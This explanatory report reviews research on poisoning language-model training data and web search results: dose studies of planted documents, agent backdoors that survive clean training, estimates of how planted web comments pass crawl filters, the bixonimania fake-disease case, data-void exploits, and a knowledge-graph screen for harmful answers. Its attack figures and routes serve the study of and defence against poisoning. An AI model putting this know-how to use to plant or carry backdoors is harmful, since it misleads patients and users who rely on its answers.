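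The table also suggests that obscure subjects are the easiest targets. *Layer of Truth* offers some evidence against this. Its models shifted more on concrete, widely known facts than on specialised ones, even though every fact received the same mixture of true and false statements. Fixing the mixture meant that the experiment did not test the main weakness of rare subjects, a shortage of true text, but the result suggests that obscurity alone does not make a fact easy to overwrite.

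Two experiments suggest how many documents it takes to instill a false belief when little or no true text accompanies them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about 40 false facts. With one document per fact, the model treated the false facts as true 8 percent of the time. The rate rose to 28 percent with 100 documents per fact, but only to 32 percent with 500. The backdoors in pretraining, by contrast, kept working in larger models with few documents. Adding documents may have had less effect here because the model had already learned the true facts in pretraining.

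The bushfire experiment needed fewer texts. Tian and Rizoiu used only 100 short false passages, but these were a high share (1.76 percent) of the small amount of text used for further training. Their result doesn't show that 100 web pages could teach a commercial model the same story during pretraining.

### Brand preferences without a trigger

The best test of the two accounts for untriggered effects comes from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues at the University of Washington. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and tried to make them favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they mixed 40 short texts into the training data. Some of the Pfizer texts, for instance, claimed that its vaccine has milder side effects. They then checked how often a model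 rated a statement praising the promoted company as more probable than the same statement with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so 52 to 55 percent of the time.

The training sets grew in proportion to the models, at about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a given poisoned share the largest model was trained on 20 times as much planted text as the smallest. At a poisoned share of 0.001 percent, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest base model and 11.2 in the largest. If the effect depended only on the poisoned share, the two increases would have been the same.

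The next table compares models trained on similar amounts of planted text, where that text made up different shares of the training data. The token counts are calculated from the model sizes and the ratio of 40 to 1.

| Planted tokens read | Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share | Rise in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
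| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 |

Even without a trigger, the amount of planted text predicts the effect much better than its share of the training data does. The estimate of 40,000 documents for Llama 2 could therefore be far too high.

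Vaccine misinformation may not behave in the same way. Few web pages argue that Moderna beats Pfizer on exactly these points, so the planted texts may have had little competition. Graf and colleagues also tested the base models in the same transcript format as the planted texts, which may have acted as a weak trigger, but similar results with plainer formats suggest that this is not the main explanation. Alternatively, larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the greater amount of clean text. If so, the same might hold for false medical claims. An experiment with a fixed set of false medical articles and training sets of several sizes would help settle the question.

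### Larger models and later training

A planted behaviour matters to the public only if it survives the training that turns a base model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, followed one through the whole process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted text intended to make an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, take a harmful action whenever it met a trigger. They trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents.

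When planted text made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, the attack using the more effective of two triggers succeeded on 13.1 percent of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9 percent for the middle one and 92.7 percent for the largest. The rate in a single exchange would be lower, because the team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as a success if any attempt produced a harmful action. In the largest model, the rate stayed between 91 and 93 percent through three stages of clean training. The poisoned model's average benchmark score after pretraining was 58.5 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model.

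All three models were trained on the same planted documents and the same amount of clean text, so the rise is due to model size alone. In practice, a larger model would also be trained on more data, and the experiment does not show whether the extra data would cancel the rise.

The study also limits what can be inferred from the figure of 250 documents. A share of 0.1 percent here meant about 500,000 short documents. With the weaker trigger, the largest model took the harmful action on 20.0 percent of prompts after one such run. The rate was 0.8 percent with 50,000 documents and 1.4 percent with 2,500. The team ran each of these smaller doses only once and attributes the higher rate at 2,500 to chance. The backdoor persisted at the smaller doses, but teaching a model a complicated action that must survive later training evidently takes far more text than teaching it to produce gibberish.

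The finding most relevant to medicine may be that the form of the planted text affected how well it worked. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant took the harmful action, and these had a success rate of 3.2 percent. Others, such as mock technical notes, stated in ordinary prose that the situation called for the action, and these had a success rate of 92.7 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model something like a fact, which later training did not contradict. False medical articles also present their claims as facts. But the behaviour in this study depended on a trigger, so its persistence is not evidence that an ordinary false belief would last.

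Results conflict on whether planted beliefs without a trigger survive later training. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* found that they do at a poisoned share of 0.1 percent. In Graf and colleagues' models, the brand preferences mostly faded, especially in larger models. At the same share, clean fine-tuning reduced the effect from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. When the planted texts had no question and answer labels, and so were more like ordinary web prose, no measurable effect remained in the largest model. The test used only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, so a remaining effect of two or three points could be chance.

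So size had opposite effects in the two 2026 studies. Competing text may explain the difference. Clean fine-tuning data never contains the trigger, so nothing in it trains the model to drop the backdoor, while any ordinary comparison or balanced answer can weaken a brand preference. The models, data and tests also differed in many other ways.

### From a comment section to the training data

In all of these experiments the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to publish them where a developer will collect them. In earlier work cited by Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. Graf and colleagues studied a more widely available route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities of three steps.

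A page must first have a comment section. The team scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent. Next, the comment must survive when software strips a page down to its main text. In a simulation, the team replaced real comments with planted ones averaging about 37 words, and 71.9 percent came through. Last, the page must pass the filters that developers use to select training data. The team used the public filters behind Dolma 3, the training set of the open Olmo models. General rules on length, repetition and the like passed 28.8 percent of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4 percent of the rest, and a quality filter passed 47.1 percent of what remained, or 5.5 percent overall. The product of the three steps is

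0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent.) To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages, which automated posting software could manage.

An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need far fewer attempts. About 4 percent of comments survive the last two steps, so about 6,300 attempts would be enough for 250 pages. Choosing only English pages would reduce the number further. However, in a separate count, Graf and colleagues found comment forms that needed no account on only 23 percent of the pages with comments. They posted successfully on their own test copies of WordPress, the most common platform, but did not try live websites for fear of doing harm. Spam filters and moderators would presumably remove many of an attacker's posts.

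A comment is also much shorter than the documents in the poisoning experiments. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and a comment has perhaps 50, so 250 pages with one planted comment each would contain only about 3 percent as much poison. Reaching the lowest vaccine dose, a million tokens, would take about 21,000 surviving comments, and getting that many would take some 500,000 posts on pages with comment sections. If the fixed-share account is right, a training set of 2 trillion tokens would take about 10 million posts. A campaign of that size would be very large, and its repetitive messages might be easy to notice. An attacker who published longer articles on their own websites would need fewer pages, but HALFLIFE does not estimate how many of those would survive.

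For the same reason, a comparison in the paper makes the danger look larger than it is. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl pages is more than Wikipedia's 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. To reach 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to post on every page in the crawl that has comments, and each page would contain a sentence or two of planted text rather than a whole article.

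Filtering also removes some attacks more effectively than others. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, gibberish survived in 1.2 percent of documents, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent. The gibberish backdoor, which needs the fewest documents, is therefore among the easiest to remove, while false claims in fluent English usually remain.

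The team examined more than a million automated advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements, because the crawler saves a page before its advertisements load. The test did not cover sponsored articles, which the website itself publishes.

The quality filter does little to keep out false claims. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 wrote a comment saying that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing the comment passed with a score almost 300 times the minimum for its topic. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds to get more of them past the filters, but the share that passed did not increase significantly. Commercial developers may use stricter filters, which outsiders cannot test in the same way.

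## An invented eye disease and other falsehoods on the open web

In early 2024 a team at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and published a few pages about it on the web. Commercial chatbots soon described it as real. The dates suggest that the first chatbots to do so found the pages by searching the web, though many press accounts treat the case as proof of poisoned training data.

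### Two blog posts and two preprints

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, the medical researcher who led the team, teaches students in medicine and psychology. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show them how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium in March 2024, according to *Bixonimania* in the newsletter aicentral. Two papers followed on Preprints.org, a server that posts research before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April and *Bixonimania* (2024), a supposed randomized trial, on 6 May.

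In the papers, bixonimania is a rare pink discoloration of the eyelids caused by blue light. In the first, it affects about 1 in 90,000 people, and a program recognises it in photographs with 92 percent accuracy. In the trial, four weeks of blue light supposedly made the skin around the eyes 15 percent darker.

The team left many signs that none of this was real. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The authors thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy and credit their funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain from *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery". The first paper calls its accuracy impressive because "this entire paper is made up", and the second describes its participants as "fifty made-up individuals". The nursing site article *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* points out that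 doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry. The papers also wrongly define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and the trial mentions skin types Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI.

Neither abstract includes an admission that the work is invented. The plainest admissions are in the body of each paper, so a chatbot would not get them if its search tool returned only the abstract. A model trained on the full text would get them, but along with many more sentences that present the disease as real.

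### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. According to the nursing site, Gemini also recommended seeing an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity told one user that 90,000 people worldwide had the disease. That number matches the first paper's figure of 1 in 90,000, given a world population of about 8.1 billion.

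Some of these answers were responses to questions that named bixonimania, and others were responses to descriptions of symptoms. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned screens and blue light.

The published accounts give examples of wrong answers but no total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. According to the nursing site's headline, ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but the article contains no such count. A thread that spread in May 2026 put the number of diagnoses at 40 million, but aicentral explains that this was OpenAI's estimate of daily use of ChatGPT for all health questions.

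By March 2026 the answers had become inconsistent. *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* (da Costa) reports that ChatGPT called the disease "made-up" on 11 March but still sometimes described it as a "proposed subtype", while Copilot called it "not widely recognized". *Nature* published a report on the experiment on 7 April. *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (Kumar, 2026) reports that many commercial models immediately began telling users that the disease was fictional after the *Nature* report.

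### A citation in a medical journal

The invented disease also reached the medical literature. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM) at a hospital in India. While discussing screen time, they called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited a source. Their measurements did not involve the claim, but a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, now supported it.

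*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives three irrelevant references as the reason, including one to a fictitious disease, and adds that the authors disagree with the decision. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers increasingly use AI tools to find references and then don't read them, though nothing published shows how the reference to the fictitious disease got into this paper.

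She also believes that the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible for later answers but not for the first ones, which appeared seven months before the paper came out in November 2024.

### Search results or training data

The order of events is the best evidence of how the chatbots first came by the disease.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Two posts on Medium |
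| 13 April 2024 | Copilot calls bixonimania a rare condition |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint appears |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | *Cureus* publishes the paper that mentions the disease |
| 11 March 2026 | ChatGPT calls the disease "made-up" |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint |

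Da Costa gives the date of Copilot's answer, but also writes that the chatbots repeated the hoax within weeks of the fake papers' appearance. If that date is right, neither paper was online yet, and Copilot could have drawn only on the Medium posts, which were at most six weeks old. For the disease to have entered the model through pretraining, its developer would have had to collect the posts, train the model on them, fine-tune it and release it in that time. Pretraining alone usually takes weeks or months for a large commercial model. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and could have found the posts in seconds.

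The claim that the chatbots learned of the disease from training data rests mainly on Osmanovic Thunström's account. She built the experiment around the web archive Common Crawl and was surprised that the chatbots picked up both the blog posts and the preprints. Aicentral states as fact that training pipelines ingested the papers. Neither offers direct evidence of this, and Osmanovic Thunström also mentions that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet.

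The small number of pages also makes pretraining a less likely explanation. The team had published only two blog posts and two papers, and even Souly and colleagues' simple backdoor failed with 100 documents. This holds even though a made-up word resembles a backdoor trigger, in that there is no competing text about it.

Some answers may have come from neither source. The sentence quoted from Copilot contains no fact about the disease, and a chatbot could write it about almost any unfamiliar word. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that the planted text reached the model, because nothing in the name suggests blue light, although the user's question might have. The strongest evidence is that some chatbots produced the name when given only symptoms. A model is very unlikely to invent the word "bixonimania" by chance, so the text must have reached those chatbots somehow.

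Models released later could more plausibly have learned of the disease in training. The *Cureus* paper entered PubMed Central, which Alber and colleagues classed as a stable source because people check what goes in. One sentence in one paper is very little text, but it passed those checks.

The corrections in April 2026 again suggest that the chatbots were searching the web, since a chatbot can find a new article in *Nature* long before its developer has trained another model. Developers may also have corrected this one answer by hand. ChatGPT's use of "made-up" in March is harder to explain because it came before the article. Its search tool may have retrieved the full text of a preprint, where the same phrase appears several times.

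Anyone could test the training explanation by questioning models that have no access to the web. Several developers have published the weights of models from 2024 and 2025, which can still be run offline. If such a model connected the name with eyelids and blue light far more often than models trained before March 2024, it must have learned the connection in training. Newer models are less useful for this test because their training data may include the many articles that expose the hoax. For a commercial chatbot, the developer could check its logs to see which pages the system had retrieved.

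A future experiment could separate the two routes, training and live search, from the start. Researchers could publish pages about a harmless invented condition, wait for Common Crawl to save them, and then delete them. A live search would no longer find the pages, so a model that repeated their claims would most likely have trained on them.

### Was it right to publish the papers?

People could also read the pages the team used to deceive chatbots. In *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, Reuther (2026) asks whether the team should have left the preprints online. The first had been online for seven months when the *Cureus* paper appeared, and the second stayed up for almost two years. The server's notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), cites "fabricated and non-authentic content" and still lists the invented authors.

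Osmanovic Thunström replies that the team consulted physicians, patients and others to make the experiment's design and release as harmless as possible. She adds that people with malicious aims could use the same method, which is a reason to expose the weakness.

The choice of disease partly supports her. It is mild, and the treatment in the first paper is glasses that filter blue light. But the same paper describes bixonimania and conjunctivitis as often mistaken for each other. A reader with an eye infection who believed this might buy glasses and put off seeing a doctor. No published account describes such a case, though as DeVerna and colleagues point out, harm from chatbot advice rarely leaves a record. The team could have reduced the risk by taking the pages down once the chatbots had repeated them, or at least once a medical journal had cited one. Leaving them up showed how far a false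 citation can spread, but it also exposed more people to it.

### One planted page on an empty subject

A data void is a subject on which the web has little or no reliable content. Bixonimania was one, because every page about it came from the people who had invented it. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how web-searching chatbots handle such subjects. They chose 56 data voids in five topic areas, published one page on each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them.

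The planted page turned up in 31 percent of answers. The chatbot used the page's content and linked to it in 28.6 percent of answers, used the content without a link in 1.0 percent, and linked to it without using the content in 1.4 percent. Only 26.8 percent of the answers that used the content included a warning about it, so roughly 22 percent of all answers repeated planted material without a warning.

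Neither the choice of chatbot nor the user's tone made a large difference. Sceptical questions slightly reduced the planted page's success and slightly increased warnings. The study was large enough to rule out big effects, such as halving the odds of success, but not smaller ones.

These rates apply to people who already know the planted term. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a parent who has read about a fictitious supplement, "Ulvexa", on a forum and asks whether it is safe for a child. They did not test broader questions, such as which supplements are safe for children, where the planted page would compete with many reliable ones. In Osmanovic Thunström's conversation about pink eyelids, the real diseases came first, which suggests that such competition helps.

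### False claims in the question or the evidence

A falsehood can also reach a chatbot through the question, for instance when a doctor pastes in a patient's notes. Omar, Sorin and colleagues at the Mount Sinai health system in New York tested this in a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*. Doctors wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. The six models tested accepted the invented detail or elaborated on it 50 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the model.

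Adding a warning to the prompt that some of the information might be wrong lowered the average error rate from 66 to 44 percent. GPT-4o, the best of the six models, went from 53 to 23 percent. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the models always chose their most likely words, made no significant difference. This suggests that treating an unfamiliar term as real was the models' most likely response, not just a result of random sampling.

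A second Mount Sinai study, which Omar and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, tested 20 models on false medical claims in several settings. Some were health myths from Reddit, and others were false recommendations that the team had inserted into real hospital discharge notes. One inserted recommendation was for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The models accepted about 32 percent of the false claims overall, including nearly half of those in discharge notes but only about 9 percent of those from Reddit.

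Omar attributes the difference to style, telling *Nature* that errors increase when the text "looks professional and written as a doctor writes". The bixonimania papers, with their abstracts and p-values, fit that explanation. But the claims also differed. Myths that circulate on Reddit have usually attracted rebuttals, which may be in a model's training data, while no rebuttals exist for a recommendation newly invented by researchers. Testing the same claims in both formats would show how much of the gap comes from style.

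*Faithfulness vs. Safety*, a January 2026 study, tested how models respond to false evidence rather than false patient details. The researchers took clinical questions with evidence from randomized trials and replaced the treatments with anything from nonsense words to toxic substances. The models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently, even when the supposed treatment was dangerous.

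Part of this is instruction-following, since the task was to answer from the evidence supplied. A doctor who asks for a summary of a new trial also wants the model to rely on the trial rather than on what it learned in training. But the same habit makes a model repeat a fabricated trial. In these experiments the researchers gave the false text directly to the model, so the rates don't account for the chance that a search would have found a better source.

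### Clinics and propaganda sites

Much false medical text on the web comes from people with something to sell. In *The American Stem Cell Sell in 2021*, the bioethicist Leigh Turner counted 1,480 US businesses that offered unlicensed and unproven stem-cell treatments at 2,754 clinics. In 2016 there were 351 such businesses. Their owners want to attract patients and may not be thinking of chatbots, but a crawler or search tool can still collect their pages.

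The number of clinics does not show how much they influence chatbots. Hospitals, regulators and researchers have also written a great deal about whether stem cells cure arthritis, but one clinic's brand-name procedure may be a data void, where the clinic's own advertising is nearly all there is to find. The results of Guerra and colleagues suggest that chatbots would be much less reliable when asked about the brand-name procedure.

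Some researchers have suspected pro-Russian websites of flooding the web with false stories so that language models will absorb them. Guerra and colleagues cite a study in which Alyukov and colleagues found Kremlin-linked sites in the answers of several popular chatbots, but attributed this to data voids (topics with few reliable sources) rather than to the volume of propaganda. Those stories were political, and the finding is about the sources that appear in answers, so it doesn't show what the same text might do in pretraining.

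If data voids are the main problem, publishing one good page on a neglected subject may help more than trying to remove every bad one. The bixonimania case is consistent with this, since many chatbots began calling the disease fictional as soon as *Nature*'s report was online, three days before the server withdrew the second preprint.

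## Repairing a poisoned model and checking its answers against a knowledge graph

An accurate web page can correct the answers of a chatbot that searches the web, but it doesn't remove a falsehood that a model learned in training. Alber and colleagues tried three ways to repair their poisoned models, but none significantly reduced harmful completions. They also built a program that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph. It flagged 91.9 percent of the harmful passages in their test but, judging by their other figures, also flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

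### Three attempted repairs

The simplest repair was to begin every prompt with an instruction to keep to evidence-based medicine and "ensure your responses are not harmful or dangerous", according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. The researchers tried this on the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the lowest dose of vaccine misinformation, 0.001 percent. But a base model has not been trained to follow instructions, and plenty of bad health advice also opens with an assurance that it is safe.

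The second repair, on the same model, was retrieval. The team used MedCPT, a small language model for medical searches, to turn 23,474,386 PubMed abstracts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each prompt, a program found the abstract with the closest embedding and put it in front of the prompt. The prompts were so short and so alike that the search returned only nine different abstracts. (The supplement mentions 30 prompts in one sentence and 20 completions in the next.) The closest abstract also may not contain a correction. A search for the dangers of a vaccine might well return a survey of people's fears about it.

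The third repair was fine-tuning the model with ten passes through MedQuAD, a set of 16,407 medical questions with answers. The team tested this on a different model, in which false text had made up 0.1 percent of the training data, a hundred times the lowest dose. Fine-tuning failed on this model, but that does not show it would fail at 0.001 percent. The team also kept the original sentence openings as prompts, although the model had just been trained to answer full questions.

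The tests were probably too small to detect a successful repair. At the lowest dose, undoing all the damage would lower the rate of harmful completions by only about 4.8 percentage points. If the poisoned model wrote harmful text 10 to 20 percent of the time, reviewers would need roughly 400 to 800 passages from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop. With 30 passages from each, even a drop from six harmful passages to two would not be significant in the one-tailed test the team used.

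Alber and colleagues call these analyses rudimentary and say that models trained to follow instructions might respond differently. They add that, in other studies, training on human or AI ratings did not eliminate hallucinations. A repair could still be useful even if some errors remained. Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether later training removes what an attacker planted. A backdoor in an agent survived three stages of clean training, but planted preferences between brands mostly faded.

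### How the screen reaches a verdict

The knowledge-graph screen checks the model's output without changing the model. First, GPT-4 lists a passage's medical claims as triplets. It is instructed to use specific terms, skip phrases such as "a medication", and prefer a few reliable triplets to many doubtful ones.

Next, MedCPT matches each part of the triplet to the most similar entry in the graph. Its developers trained this 110-million-parameter model on PubMed searches and the articles that users then clicked. It can match "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains an exact match, the program ignores looser ones.

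The graph is a reduced version of BIOS, which its developers compiled automatically from PubMed Central and PubMed Abstracts. Alber and colleagues removed synonyms, which left 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. The program treats a claim as true if its matched triplet is in this graph. Otherwise, it treats the claim as false and counts it against the passage.

Negative claims need an extra step, because a knowledge graph mostly records what is true and seldom what is not. The supplement gives the example "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke". A hemorrhagic stroke is bleeding in the brain, and aspirin makes blood clot less easily, so the sentence is correct. The program handles it as follows:

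1. GPT-4 extracts the triplet "aspirin, does not treat, hemorrhagic stroke".
2. MedCPT matches it to "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke", because embedding models tend to match a negative phrase to its positive counterpart.
3. That triplet is not in the graph, so the first verdict is "false".
4. A language-processing tool called spaCy detects the "not", and the program reverses the verdict to "true".

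This step can accept dangerous claims when the graph is incomplete. Suppose that a drug damages the liver but the graph does not list this side effect. If a passage claims that the drug does not damage the liver, the program finds no link between the drug and liver damage, reaches the verdict "false" and reverses it to "true". Poisoners have good reason to write such claims, and the prompt that Alber and colleagues used to generate their own false articles included the suggestion to downplay the risks of procedures.

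The screen's main advantage is that it needs only the text of an answer, so a hospital could apply it to any chatbot without access to the weights or training data, and without knowing which falsehoods an attacker had planted. NYU Langone describes it as model independent, interpretable, nearly instantaneous and easy to run on consumer-grade hardware. A doctor who disagrees with a verdict can look at the triplet that caused it, which is much easier than working out why a language model called a passage dangerous. The hardware claim fits MedCPT and the graph better than the whole system, because the tested version also used GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

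### Harmful passages caught and harmless ones flagged

For whole passages, the screen had a sensitivity of 91.9 percent, a precision of 80.3 percent and an accuracy of 78.1 percent. The article's abstract gives the sensitivity together with an F1 score of 85.7 percent. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

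It is high only when both are high, but it does not account for specificity. The supplement does not list the screen's specificity, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

Let h be the share of test passages that were harmful. The screen missed 8.1 percent of them, or 0.081h. A precision of 80.3 percent means 197 false alarms for every 803 correct flags, so false alarms came to 0.919h × 197/803, or about 0.2255h. Since accuracy was 78.1 percent, all errors together made up 21.9 percent of passages:

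0.081h + 0.2255h = 0.219

By this calculation, h is about 0.71. In a test of 1,000 passages, about 715 would be harmful, and the screen would flag 657 of them. It would also flag 161 of the 285 harmless ones, which gives a specificity of only about 44 percent.

Most of the test passages were harmful, so a program that flagged every passage would have a precision of 71 percent, a sensitivity of 100 percent and an F1 score of about 83 percent. The screen's F1 score of 85.7 percent is only slightly better.

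The supplement also reports ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. The table adds specificity, calculated the same way, to the published results for whole passages.

| Version | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 | Specificity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS graph with MedCPT | 91.9% | 80.3% | 85.7% | 44% |
| UMLS instead of BIOS | 94.5% | 72.1% | 81.8% | 8% |
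| BioClinicalBERT instead of MedCPT | 92.8% | 74.3% | 82.5% | 20% |
| BERT-base instead of MedCPT | 92.8% | 73.6% | 82.1% | 17% |
| Manual extraction instead of GPT-4 | 93.0% | 80.9% | 86.5% | 78% |
| Flagging every passage (calculated) | 100% | 71% | 83% | 0% |

With UMLS as the knowledge graph, the screen flagged 92 percent of harmless passages but still had an F1 score of 81.8 percent. Alber and colleagues found that UMLS has too few links other than synonyms, and no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. F1 scores also understate the effect of the embedding model. Specificity with MedCPT was more than twice as high as with BioClinicalBERT, which was trained on hospital notes, or the general-purpose BERT-base.

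The row for manual extraction is the most encouraging, with a specificity of about 78 percent. "Manual" presumably means that people rather than GPT-4 wrote out the triplets. If so, many of the false alarms may come from the extraction step, which newer language models could improve. But only about half of the passages in the manual test were harmful, so the two tests must have used different sets and their results are not directly comparable.

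At the level of single triplets, the basic version had an F1 score of 77.1 percent. Handling negations raised it to 77.9 percent and preferring exact matches to 80.4 percent. The team also tried a rule that some relations exclude each other (a drug that "may treat" a disease cannot also be a "contraindication" for it). They left it out because it added only 0.1 points and someone would have to write such rules by hand for every pair of relations. By the same calculation as before, about 70 percent of the triplets were false, so flagging every triplet would score 82 percent, slightly more than the full system.

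In a test under ideal conditions, the matching program correctly classified 99.4 percent of 100,000 samples. Some were triplets taken directly from the graph, and others were scrambled so that they no longer appeared in it. The test shows that the program can find what is in the graph, but it doesn't measure how well the graph covers medicine, because it defined a true claim as one that the graph contained.

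In another comparison, the team replaced the graph with GPT-4, which judged each triplet true or false. They told it to answer "false" if a claim was uncertain or disputed, so this method also treated unknown claims as harmful. The supplement gives the instructions but no scores. Both methods start from the triplets that GPT-4 extracts, so any claim it misses or garbles during extraction affects both.

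### When most answers are harmless

A chatbot that people want to use will produce a much smaller share of harmful text than this test contained. If 100 of 1,000 answers were harmful and the screen's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag 92 harmful answers and 508 harmless ones. About 15 percent of the warnings would be correct, and 60 percent of all answers would carry a warning. If only 1 percent of answers were harmful, fewer than 2 percent of the warnings would be correct.

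The specificity could be higher for a better chatbot, whose harmless answers may be clearer than those of a small base model, or lower, because a good chatbot gives longer answers with more claims. For individual triplets, specificity was about 52 percent. If a single triplet missing from the graph flagged a passage and errors were independent, a harmless answer with three true claims would pass only about 14 percent of the time.

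So many false alarms would make the screen nearly useless as a warning to patients, who would soon learn to ignore it. It could work better as a first filter before a more careful check. It would miss only 8 of the 100 harmful ones, but a second system would still have to examine 600 of all 1,000 answers.

The screen could also be used to compare two models. If one wrote harmful passages 4.8 percentage points more often than the other, the screen would flag about 1.7 percentage points more of its passages. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 13,000 passages from each model, which is far too many for human reviewers to check but feasible for a program. The two models would have to write in a similar style, because the screen would also flag more passages from a model that made more specific claims.

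### Claims that a graph cannot judge

The false alarms occur largely because the screen treats any triplet missing from the graph as false. The reduced BIOS graph has 416,302 triplets, while its 21,706 concepts can form more than 470 million ordered pairs. Most of those pairs have no medical connection, but some of the missing triplets are facts that no one has published or that the automatic compiler overlooked. A new drug appears in few triplets at first, so the screen would tend to reject correct advice about it.

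The screen misses other harmful claims because triplets leave out doses, durations, ages and conditions. The triplet "aspirin, may treat, headache" is the same whether the passage recommends one tablet or fifty. If GPT-4 reduced a passage recommending craniotomy without anaesthesia to "craniotomy, may treat, brain tumour", the screen would not flag it.

Treatments that are each correct can also be dangerous together, as with ibuprofen and warfarin. A screen that checks each triplet separately would accept a prescription for both unless the passage claimed that they were safe together.

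An omission produces no triplet to check. If a chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to rest and does not mention calling an ambulance, the answer may contain no false claim. Most severe errors in the NOHARM test were omissions, so a screen that checks only what an answer contains would miss much of the danger from ordinary chatbots. Such a screen is better suited to detecting poisoning, because false articles mostly add claims.

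Vague claims can also go unchecked, because GPT-4 is instructed to leave out claims that are too general. For example, "Many patients recover without medication" names neither a drug nor a disease, but it could persuade someone to stop taking a drug they need.

### A graph built from poisoned papers

A screen based on medical literature is only as reliable as the papers behind it. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether one fabricated abstract could corrupt a knowledge graph built from 3,818,528 real ones and covering 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. Researchers use such graphs to search for new treatments. A program turns each drug and disease into an embedding, then ranks all the drugs by their apparent relevance to a disease.

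The team first inserted a single false link between a drug and a disease directly into the graph. This raised the share of drugs ranked in the top ten for their target disease from 1.9 percent to 64.3 percent. Most drugs have so few links that one more can change their rank drastically.

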